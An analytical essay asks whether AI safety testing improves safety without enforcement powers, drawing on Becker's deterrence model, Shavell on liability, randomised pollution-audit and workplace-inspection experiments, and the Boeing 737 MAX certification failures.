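# Does AI Evaluation Produce Safety Without Enforcement? Evidence from Aviation, Nuclear Power, Medical Devices and AI Law

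## Evaluation and enforcement: what each does and how they combine

AI safety evaluation is the testing of AI models to find out what they can do, how they behave and what harm they could cause. Developers test their own models, and several governments, including those of the UK, the United States, Japan and Singapore, have set up institutes to test them too. The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the largest, with about 100 staff from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

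The institute gives its findings to the developer but cannot make the developer act on them. It cannot even compel a company to engage with it, as Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. How much the testing achieves is therefore an open question. Long before AI, aviation, nuclear power and medicine faced the same question of whether competent examination makes a product safer by itself, or only when someone can punish a company, or stop its sales, for ignoring the result.

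### The terms

A restaurant kitchen gives an everyday example of each term that the question needs.

*Evaluation* is a structured test or examination of a product, model or organisation that produces a finding about its safety. For example, a technician might swab a chopping board and count the bacteria. *Evaluation capacity* is the staff, methods, access and equipment that make the finding reliable. For the swab test, these are a trained technician, a sound procedure, permission to enter the kitchen and an incubator. In an *audit*, a party outside the company verifies the company's claims and practices against a stated standard. A supermarket might hire a firm to check that a sandwich supplier keeps its fridges at the temperature written in the contract.

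*Enforcement* is any mechanism that imposes a consequence for an unsafe finding or for refusing examination, such as a council closing a kitchen because of rats. *Licensing* forbids an activity or product until an authority approves it. The authority can later withdraw its approval, for example from a bar that sells alcohol to children. *Inspection* is examination by an authority with a legal right of entry or access. A hygiene officer does not need the chef's consent to examine a kitchen, so inspection belongs partly to evaluation and partly to enforcement. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm, which courts impose after the event, for example by making a restaurant compensate guests it has poisoned.

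An *assurance regime* is the set of standards, evaluators, duties and sanctions that gives outsiders justified confidence in a product. People who eat at a restaurant in an unfamiliar town depend on one. Inspectors check that restaurants follow hygiene rules, and owners who break them face penalties.

AI evaluations cover much more than the swab does. *Under the radar?* (2024), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, lists capabilities, risks, performance, behaviour and social impact among the things that evaluations of foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build products) are meant to assess. An outside evaluator can also check a developer's claims about its own model. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* stresses independence because an evaluator without a conflict of interest can choose which risks to look for as well as how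 to test for them.

### From hazard to correction

Six links connect a hazard to its correction, and a failure at any of them can leave the hazard in place.

| Link | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The evaluator obtains the product, the site or the records | The company refuses, or hands over a different version from the one it sells |
| Test | The evaluator examines the product for the hazard | The method misses it |
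| Finding | The evaluator records a result that others can rely on | The result is vague, or never reaches anyone who could use it |
| Duty to act | A rule obliges a particular party to respond | No rule exists, or it sets no deadline |
| Sanction | An authority imposes a cost on a party that ignores the duty | The authority lacks the power or does not use it |
| Correction | The company repairs, restricts or withdraws the product | The repair comes late or does not work |

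Evaluation provides access, testing and findings, while enforcement provides duties, sanctions and corrections. Enforcers secure corrections through corrective orders, which are binding instructions to fix a fault, restrict use or withdraw a product. The table suggests four questions to ask about any accident or near miss: who found the hazard, who had the power to act, whether they used that power, and how safety changed as a result.

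This division is slightly oversimplified in two places. First, evaluators often depend on enforcement for access, because a company with something to hide has the most reason to keep them out, and only a legal right of entry can overcome a determined refusal. Second, companies sometimes correct a problem that an evaluation finds without any duty or sanction. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," one of the AI Security Institute's computer scientists told The Star about the developers whose models the institute tests. This is evidence that voluntary correction happens, but it comes from an evaluator that needs the companies' goodwill to keep testing. A company's willingness to make a cheap repair is also little evidence that it would make an expensive one.

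Enforcement needs evaluation just as much. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, argued in *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) that better evaluations of AI systems and more information about them will make it easier for regulators of every kind to enforce the law. The agency took no position on how to organise the enforcement. It cited the policy researcher Alex Engler, who had observed in 2023 that many US agencies lacked both the authority to demand data, code and models and the technical ability to audit them.

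### The deterrence condition

Economists' standard model of how finding and punishing violations combine comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that a person breaks a rule when the expected benefit exceeds what the person could get by doing something else. He meant the analysis to cover all violations, including tax evasion and white-collar crime, so it extends easily to a company that skips a safety measure.

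Suppose an offence brings in an amount Y, the punishment is equivalent to losing an amount f, and the probability of punishment is p. An offender who is indifferent to risk then expects to gain Y − p × f. For a company that leaves a fault in its product, the gain is the money it saves, which is the cost of compliance, c. The company therefore complies when

c < p × f,

that is, when compliance costs less than the probability of detection times the penalty.

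In a hypothetical case, a developer learns that its new model would help users break into computer networks. Fixing the model would cost £10 million in staff time and delayed sales.

| Probability of detection | Penalty on detection | Expected penalty | Does the £10m repair pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £0 | £0 | No |
| 90% | £0 | £0 | No |
| 20% | £20m | £4m | No |
| 90% | £20m | £18m | Yes |
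| 1% | £20m | £0.2m | No |
| 1% | £200m | £2m | No |

Raising detection from 20% to 90% has no effect on the decision to repair if the penalty is zero, but with a penalty of £20 million it makes the repair the cheaper choice. A tenfold increase in the penalty achieves little when evaluators find one fault in a hundred; at that rate the penalty would have to exceed £1 billion before the repair became cheaper. The expected penalty is the detection rate multiplied by the fine, so increasing either has more effect when the other is large. With a £20 million fine, for example, each extra percentage point of detection adds £200,000 to the expected penalty.

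In Becker's model p is the probability of conviction, which can be lower than the probability of detection because a detected fault may go unpunished. Suppose, still with invented figures, that evaluators detect 90% of faults but the authority imposes its £20 million fine in only half of those cases. The expected penalty falls to £9 million, less than the £10 million the developer stands to keep. A legal power deters much less than it appears to on paper if the authority seldom uses it.

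Becker also pointed out that if offenders are indifferent to risk, only the product p × f matters, so the state could save money on police and courts by catching very few offenders and imposing enormous punishments on them. He recognized that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. Companies present a further obstacle, because a fine cannot take more than a company has. Past that point only better detection adds deterrence, so even people who care mainly about penalties have a good reason to support evaluation capacity.

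The condition may not describe real firms well. The statistical work that Becker cited covered seven felonies in American states, including burglary and car theft, and found that the probability of conviction usually had a stronger effect than the severity of punishment. Companies may respond differently, and field experiments on pollution audits in Gujarat and workplace inspections in the United States are more relevant. The condition also assumes that the company knows about the fault. If it doesn't, a finding can change its behavior even without the prospect of a penalty. How much evaluation can achieve without enforcement therefore depends largely on whether developers more often miss hazards or know about them and consider the repair too expensive.

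### Consequences that need no regulator

The penalty in the condition can be lost customers rather than a fine. Suppose the invented developer faces no regulator, but buyers who hear of the fault would cancel contracts worth £12 million in profit. At 20% detection, the expected loss is £2.4 million and the developer leaves the fault in place. At 90%, the expected loss is £10.8 million and the developer repairs it. Better evaluation is enough to bring about the repair in this case, provided the buyers learn of the finding. If the evaluator tells only the developer, the expected loss falls to zero.

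*Liability for Accidents* (2008), by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell, makes the general argument that customers who know a product's risks perfectly will pay less for a risky one, which gives the producer the right incentive to make it safe even without liability. Customers who know the risks imperfectly do not exert that pressure. The argument also assumes that the victims are customers. If somebody else's AI model is used to break into a network, the network's owner never bought the model and so has no business to take elsewhere.

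Insurers can attach consequences to a company's level of care through the terms they set. Shavell shows that if an insurer can observe how much care a company takes, it will set the premium to match the expected harm, and the company will take the right amount of care to keep the premium down. An insurer that cannot observe care will typically sell only partial cover, and the company will tend to take too little care. An evaluation is one way for an insurer to observe care, so the quality of testing partly determines whether insurance improves safety or weakens the company's incentive to take care.

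Procurement rules apply before the sale. A hospital or ministry can require an outside test report for every model it buys, and a large enough buyer can change what a developer does for all its customers. The effect of staff pressure is harder to estimate. Engineers with scarce skills can object, resign or go public, and they often learn of a bad test result before any outsider does. Their influence depends on how easily the company can replace them.

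### Liability compared with rules in advance

Lawsuits come after the harm, whereas licensing and safety standards apply before it. Shavell's classic *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) uses four considerations to compare the two: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, works out how the first three interact. A company spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society would like the company to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

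x + p(x) × h.

But the company has assets of only y, and victims sue with probability q. So it minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Unless q is 1 and the assets cover the harm, the company takes less care than it should. An invented case shows how large the gap can be. If a model could cause £50 billion of damage, its developer has £5 billion, and the chance of a successful suit is one half, the developer faces £2.5 billion of expected liability per accident, a twentieth of the harm. Suits are least likely, Shavell notes, where the harm is hard to trace to its source or spreads thinly over many people.

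Regulation avoids both problems because a company must meet the standard before it operates, whatever its assets and whether or not anyone would sue. But in Shavell's model the regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Safer companies then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. In most cases, Shavell recommends combining a standard somewhat lower than regulation alone would require with liability, which leads the more dangerous companies to take more care than the standard demands. If small assets or unlikely suits weaken liability enough, regulation alone works as well as the combination.

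Where AI falls depends on facts that the theory leaves open, and the least settled is who knows more about the danger. A developer knows its own model better than any official, which favours liability. But in an extension of Shavell's model, the regulator can know something that companies do not, and liability works even less well if the companies underestimate the danger as a result. A government institute that tests many companies' models and has access to secret intelligence could plausibly be in that position. Building evaluation capacity therefore changes the comparison between liability and regulation, because it reduces the ignorance that makes regulation clumsy.

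Shavell reports estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. It incurs those costs only after harm has occurred, while a regulator has to be paid every year. He also describes a gap in the negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if it took less care than the courts consider due. He says courts have difficulty fitting some kinds of conduct into that standard, such as research and development, which is much of what an AI company does.

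### Three positions on AI

Some argue that governments should build capacity before writing rules. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which set out the purpose of what is now the AI Security Institute, argued that governments need to understand the technology better to make effective policy, and that tests touching on national security require knowledge only governments hold. Ministers have maintained that position. Asked in October 2025 whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security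 Incidents* (2026).

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues make a related case for the United States in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They warn against heavy regulation before anyone has shown that companies can comply with it and that compliance would reduce the harm. No US agency was well placed to audit AI systems when they wrote, and they doubted that outside auditors would be independent or accurate enough to do so instead. They would start by closing information gaps, for instance through adverse event reporting, and by exploring oversight of private auditors. Their doubts about how much the language models of 2023 added to the risk of biological weapons are now dated, but their argument about institutions does not depend on them.

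The difficulty for this camp is that "later" may not come. *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024) recorded that the new Labour government had announced binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. Almost two years afterwards, Narayan was still only leaving the possibility open. A defender could reply that the technology was changing too fast for the government to settle on a sensible rule, and that a bad statute is harder to withdraw than a bad test.

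The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that evaluation without public powers is inadequate. Its case rests partly on the limits of the tests. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* summarised its research as showing that evaluations alone cannot determine whether products built on a model are safe. The institute's *Safety first?* also called for statutory powers to replace the UK's voluntary approach. In July 2026 the institute proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when harm appears, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Those powers would supply the legal access, the duty and the sanction that the AI Security Institute lacks. They would not improve a weak test, and a regulator that relies on one may block a release wrongly.

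The institute looks to other industries for evidence. Smakman and Davies drew on expert interviews and literature reviews covering pharmaceuticals, financial services and climate policy in the UK, and concluded that voluntary schemes are no substitute for regulators with meaningful enforcement powers. They also want regulators and independent bodies, rather than companies, to lead test design, because companies could otherwise game the tests. All three sectors already have statutory regulation, so the study can describe how such regulation works but cannot compare them with a similar sector that lacks it.

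A third view is that private audits, demanded by insurers, buyers and investors, can provide much of the evaluation and enforcement. *How insurance substitutes regulation*, published by the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, makes this case for risky industries in general. It argues that government agencies have few resources, often inspect only a small sample of what they regulate, and fall behind the companies they oversee, while courts see only the evidence that the parties bring. Private insurers can set standards and monitor safety in place of government or alongside it, and in some fields they already do. Applied to AI, an insurer would ask for an audit before offering cover, a bank before lending, and a corporate customer before signing a contract. Proposals for AI Assurance Levels, which would grade audits by the confidence they justify, fit this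 approach.

It is less clear than it seems how far this pressure would go without the state. A liability insurer cares about a client's safety because a court might make the client pay, so the insurer's pressure comes partly from liability law. That pressure weakens when victims rarely sue. It also weakens when the possible harm far exceeds both the policy limit and the developer's assets, because the insurer then has little reason to charge for the excess and the developer has little reason to avoid it. Buyers and investors have reason to be careful even without a court, but they want to know whether the product will hurt them, and an audit commissioned for that purpose may never examine the harm the product could do to others.

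## Field experiments: pollution audits in Gujarat and workplace inspections in the United States

Since 1996, Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, has required private audits of pollution, a kind of harm that buyers and investors tend to ignore. Under a scheme introduced by the state's High Court, industrial plants likely to pollute heavily must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor. They knew of no earlier reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

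### Auditors who work for the plant

An auditor in Gujarat spends about a day at a plant in each of three seasons, samples its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme is strict on paper, as the board can decertify an auditor who files false reports, and if a plant submits no audit, the board can close it or cut off its water and electricity.

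Audit prices suggested that auditors were not doing the work. Plants outside the reform reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit (roughly $480), while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. In interviews, auditors and plant representatives said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the scheme, arguing that the board was not following up on the audits, but lost the case.

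The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories with less than $2 million of capital. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

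Near the end of the second year, the researchers also backchecked some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The legal limit for suspended particles in chimney gas is 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the readings for these particles show how the old system worked.

| Share of particle readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | Auditors' reports | Independent backchecks |
|---|---|---|
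| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

At the plants that hired their own auditor, auditors reported 7% of particle readings as above the limit, but 59% were above it in the backchecks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The reform cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

The improvement did not come from better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied than at its other plants. These firms evidently had the skill and equipment to measure pollution but had lacked a reason to report it. This is why it also matters who pays the auditor in proposals for AI audits.

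The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution fell through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus itself had an effect, though the researchers did not randomise its timing. They doubt that higher fees alone would have achieved much, since an unmonitored auditor could simply keep the extra money.

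### From honest reports to lower emissions

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups, except those also receiving extra inspections in a parallel experiment. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

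A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average pollution gap between the two groups. The gap shrinks to 0.14 standard deviations if the top 0.5% of readings are capped and to 0.11 if the top 1% are. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had records of violations and other samples from them were also far above average. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution at the worst plants without bringing many of them within the legal limit.

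The way the board used penalties may explain this result. In the year before the experiment, it cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten, so its threats were credible. But according to its records, it kept the harshest penalties for extreme cases. It threatened closure or ordered a power cut in under 10% of cases where an inspection found pollution less than 50% over the limit, and in more than 70% of cases where pollution was above ten times the limit.

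The fall in emissions follows the same pattern. Plants in the cleaner three-quarters of the distribution hardly changed, while the dirtiest fifth cut their pollution substantially. This is what the deterrence condition predicts, but the evidence that the penalties caused the pattern is indirect, because the researchers randomised the auditing and did not change the penalties. The estimates for individual parts of the distribution are also imprecise, and very dirty plants may have been able to cut pollution most cheaply.

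Despite the threat of closure, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group submitted no audit report each year. Some said they were exempt, and others had changed products or closed. The emissions data suggest that some especially dirty plants avoided audits under the old system, a problem that better auditors could not solve.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and that the benefit from lower pollution was $7,300. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions and count only part of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

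### Twice as many inspections

The parallel experiment, with the same regulator, is the closest available test of what more evaluation achieves when penalties stay the same. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the researchers doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. Those plants increased their compliance only slightly.

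Duflo and colleagues attribute this result to poor targeting rather than a lack of sanctions. When the board chooses which plants to inspect, it concentrates on those it expects to be dirtiest. These may receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants receive fewer than one. Inspections assigned at random don't make use of the board's knowledge of which plants are likely to pollute most. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections assigned by the board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

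An invented example shows why doubling the visits might do so little. Suppose a plant slightly over the limit has a 5% chance, at each inspection, of a closure that would cost it 1 million rupees. A second inspection raises its expected penalty from 50,000 rupees to about 100,000, but if cleaning up costs 200,000, polluting is still cheaper. A plant far over the limit, with a 70% chance of closure at each of ten visits, is already almost certain to be closed, so an eleventh visit adds very little to its expected penalty. Extra inspections matter most for plants that would face a heavy penalty but currently go unnoticed, and random selection reaches few of them.

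The board does miss plants it might want to punish. Duflo and colleagues found that its information on pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. This helps reconcile the two experiments. Honest audits gave the board better information about the plants it might want to punish, whereas many random inspections went to plants it would probably have let off with a letter. Better evaluation can therefore improve safety without an increase in penalties, provided it exposes violations the regulator is willing to punish.

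### Random inspections in California

Random inspections had a clearer effect in American workplaces. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 California workplaces that safety inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. According to the Department of Labor's review of the study, they tracked how each group changed over time. Random selection avoids a common problem in inspection research, which is that inspectors usually go where they expect trouble.

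Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. Those figures imply that the average injury cost about 19% less, which would fit a fall in serious injuries. The researchers detected no harm to sales, credit ratings, employment, wages or the firms' chances of staying in business. According to Scientific American's *Job Killer?*, they estimated that extending such inspections nationwide would save about $6 billion.

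These inspections combined evaluation with enforcement. Some managers may have fitted a missing machine guard because the inspector pointed it out, and others because they already knew about it and now risked a fine. The injury figures cannot show which was more common. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed another group of workplaces that received the same visit from an adviser with no power to penalise anyone.

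Toffel nevertheless concluded that random, mandatory inspections are a better investment than voluntary compliance programmes. The results support investing in such inspections, but they provide little evidence that inspections are better than voluntary programmes, because the study compared inspections only with no inspections.

One likely reason random visits worked better in California than in Gujarat is that the California study compared a visit with no visit, while many Gujarat plants already knew their inspectors well. Among the plants in the audit experiment that submitted reports, nearly four-fifths had been inspected in the year before it began. They would have learned little from another visit about their own pollution or what the board would tolerate. Some workplace hazards may also be much cheaper to fix than a factory's waste water.

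Choosing workplaces more carefully would probably have helped in the United States too. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run a programme aimed at workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. A 2017 conference paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries. It estimated that OSHA could avert 66% more injuries at the workplaces it inspects without spending more. The estimate comes from a simulation rather than a trial, but like the Gujarat model, it implies that regulators can gain a lot by choosing better which sites to inspect.

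### Publicity as a penalty

In 2009 OSHA began issuing a press release whenever a violation led to a fine of at least $40,000. The releases went to local media and trade publications, as Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* describes. An employer fined $41,000 had probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the first was due a press release, so employers just above and just below the threshold could be compared.

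Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used this cutoff to estimate how the publicity affected other employers. His data covered about 150,000 inspections, according to IDP's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?*. Publicising one workplace's violations led others to comply substantially better and have fewer injuries. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

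The 210 figure is high partly because an inspection mainly affects the workplace that receives it, whereas a news story reaches every employer who reads it. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), separates the effect on the publicised firm from the effect on firms that want to avoid similar publicity, and the figure in the published abstract concerns the second effect. Publicity could not replace inspections, since every release depended on an inspector finding a violation and the agency imposing a fine.

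Fines just above and just below $40,000 were nearly the same, so the difference Johnson measured came from the publicity. This is good evidence that bad publicity can deter companies beyond the effect of a fine. It is less clear whether publicity would deter them without any fine, because readers might take a warning less seriously if it came from a body that had never been willing to act on its findings.

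Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were mainly trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. Workers care about their own safety at work, and they can organise or leave. In a summary of his research, the American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might weaken the effect, though social media could offer another channel. The effect would also be weaker for a product that harms people outside the company, unless employees cared enough to act on their behalf.

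### Limits of the experiments

All four studies took place where a regulator could already punish violations. None compared evaluation backed by penalties with equally competent evaluation that had no penalties behind it. The Gujarat audits come closest to isolating the value of honest findings, but the audit reports went to a board that plant operators knew could cut off their electricity. A finding from a body with no such power might have had less effect, or none.

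The hazards were also unusually easy to measure. A laboratory can measure the concentration of a pollutant and compare it with a legal limit, and a second team can take another sample from the same pipe. Backchecks depend on being able to repeat a measurement in this way. If two competent evaluators can reasonably disagree about how dangerous a product is, a gap between their findings does not show that either cheated, and paying auditors to agree could lead them to copy one another.

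Most of the Gujarat plants were small, and a textile factory without power earns nothing. A government may find it much harder to shut down a large company whose products other businesses rely on. Auditors visited the plants three times a year and the board sent its own inspectors, so plants had many chances to learn how both behaved. A company that releases one major product a year would learn more slowly, and so would its evaluators.

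Duflo and colleagues expect the design of a reform to vary with the market. They suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need a long time to understand a client's business, as in financial accounting. They add that auditors in a market with only a few firms have more reputation to lose, but in their view recent American history shows that concern for reputation is not enough without oversight. The Gujarat reform ran for two years, and the researchers warn that it might have weakened with time because the people doing the backchecks could eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

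## Aviation: aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft manufacturer, unlike the factories in Gujarat, is a large company that releases a new model only every several years, and airlines around the world depend on it. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can refuse to approve a design, order repairs and ground a whole fleet. The FAA had these powers when the Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017. After the first fatal crash in 2018, its own staff forecast more, but it grounded the aircraft only after a second crash. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

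### How the FAA approves an aircraft

An airliner needs three kinds of approval. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the manufacture of aircraft to that design, and an airworthiness certificate covers each aircraft. If a fault appears later, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires operators to repair the aircraft or change how they fly it. The FAA can also ground the fleet.

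Manufacturers often modify an old design instead of starting a new one. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX is its twelfth derivative. Boeing applied for an amended type certificate in 2012 and received it in March 2017. Under the Changed Product Rule, the FAA assesses the changed parts and any parts the changes affect, but it need not reassess the rest. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that some of the standards applied to the MAX dated from 1967. The panel found that the FAA had followed the rule, and that the rule dealt well with single changes but poorly with the combined effect of many.

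Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets manufacturers' employees make many safety findings on its behalf. This is known as delegated certification. For the MAX, the FAA delegated a high percentage of the findings to Boeing's engineers. An FAA office in Seattle supervised them and made the remaining findings.

Most aviation authorities delegate in this way because manufacturers employ the engineers who know the aircraft best. But these engineers depend on the company whose work they approve, as Gujarat's auditors did and private certifiers of medical devices do. The joint panel did not think delegating a high share of the work was dangerous, provided the FAA stayed closely involved.

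On paper, the FAA is closely involved in certification. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit regimes to advise governments on testing AI. It found that public bodies in aviation were heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. The study did not measure how well the regimes worked. The MAX shows that an authority can take part in every stage and still depend on the company for its information.

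### What the certification missed

The MAX has different engines from earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make it handle like the older models (FAA, 2022). Similar handling also saved airlines money, because pilots who already flew the 737 needed less training.

MCAS responds to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle is too large, the wing can lose lift, so the software moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The first two safety issues the FAA (2021) listed were that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor and that it could reset and repeat its command. One faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly in level flight.

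Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. It then extended the software to low speeds, which made a system that the joint panel called relatively benign much more aggressive. Boeing had already analysed what would happen if parts of the system failed, and it did not redo that analysis. The table of hazards still gave the preliminary limits on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, so the FAA was relying on an analysis of an earlier version.

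The analysis was thin even for the earlier version. Boeing's engineers had identified false readings from a single sensor as a possible failure but had not analysed it, relying instead on "engineering judgment". They had also assumed that repeated activations would be no worse than a single one. These details come from a Boeing presentation to the FAA in December 2018, after the first crash. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reproduces its main points.

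A 2012 simulator test should also have led Boeing to change the design or the training. One of its test pilots flew a simulation in which MCAS activated wrongly. In its guidance, the FAA expects a pilot to recognise and react to this kind of fault within four seconds. The test pilot took more than ten and described the outcome as "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA.

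The FAA's flight-test staff knew that Boeing had changed the MCAS software, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training did not, according to a timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general, summarised in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*.

| Group | Knowledge before the first crash |
|---|---|
| Boeing engineers and test pilots | Some knew of the simulator result |
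| Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX | Says he did not learn of the result until 2020 |
| FAA flight-test staff | Knew that Boeing had changed MCAS |
| FAA certification engineers and training staff | Key staff did not know of the change |
| Airline pilots | Most did not know that MCAS existed |

The pilots did not know about MCAS because the FAA had approved Boeing's request to remove it from the flight manual. The FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed did not fully understand the software, so it could not judge whether the removal was safe.

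Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But two leading Republicans agreed with the Democrats that the FAA had followed its certification process but had relied on assumptions it now needed to re-evaluate, according to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*. The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process, as did the FAA's Seattle office, which concluded in a February 2019 draft review that Boeing had not broken the rules.

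The 737 MAX crashed even though it met the rules, so the FAA had measured the wrong thing. The FAA checked whether Boeing had complied with each standard. The joint panel warned that as systems grow more complex and interact in unexpected ways, an aircraft can comply with every standard and still be unsafe. Even a regulator with harsher penalties would have had no violation to punish, at least on the FAA's own reading of the rules.

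Delegation's contribution is harder to judge. The panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently, that its Seattle office may have had too few specialists, and that some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical features. It also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that the delegation programme did not make these engineers independent enough. But the FAA's flight-test staff were government employees, and what they knew about MCAS still did not reach their colleagues. Ending delegation would have removed the conflict of interest, but information could still have failed to circulate within the FAA.

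### The forecast of further crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA quickly learned that a faulty sensor had triggered the MCAS software. On 7 November it issued an emergency airworthiness directive that told pilots how to respond if the stabiliser moved on its own. An early draft of the directive mentioned MCAS, but the FAA deleted the reference. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for more information.

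FAA staff then estimated the danger to the rest of the fleet, using the agency's standard method for assessing risk after an accident. They completed the analysis on 3 December and presented it to a review board in Seattle on 11 December. They calculated that if Boeing did not fix MCAS, a future fleet of 4,800 MAX aircraft could suffer more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, even with the directive in force. This implied more than 2,900 deaths. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

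A rough calculation shows why officials might not have seen this as an overwhelming case for grounding. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years accumulates 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15 crashes amount to one per 9,600 aircraft-years. The MAX fleet had grown to 387 aircraft by March 2019. At that size, it would fly about 226 aircraft-years in the seven months before the expected fix. If the risk was the same for every aircraft and year, the chance of another crash in that time was about 2%.

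The weak point was FAA staff's assumption that only one in a hundred pilots would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. The expected number of crashes rises in proportion to that failure rate.

| Share of pilots who fail to respond correctly | Crashes over the life of the fleet | Expected crashes in the seven months before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 0.02 |
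| 10% | 150 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 750 | 1.2 |

The FAA had little basis for choosing the first row. Boeing's test pilot had reacted too slowly in a simulator test, and the Lion Air crew had not saved their aircraft. In the FAA's defence, the Lion Air pilots had flown before the directive, and later crews would have read it. The agency may also not have known about the simulator test. Stephen Dickson, who headed the FAA when the committee investigated, did not answer directly when the committee's chairman asked whether the agency had known.

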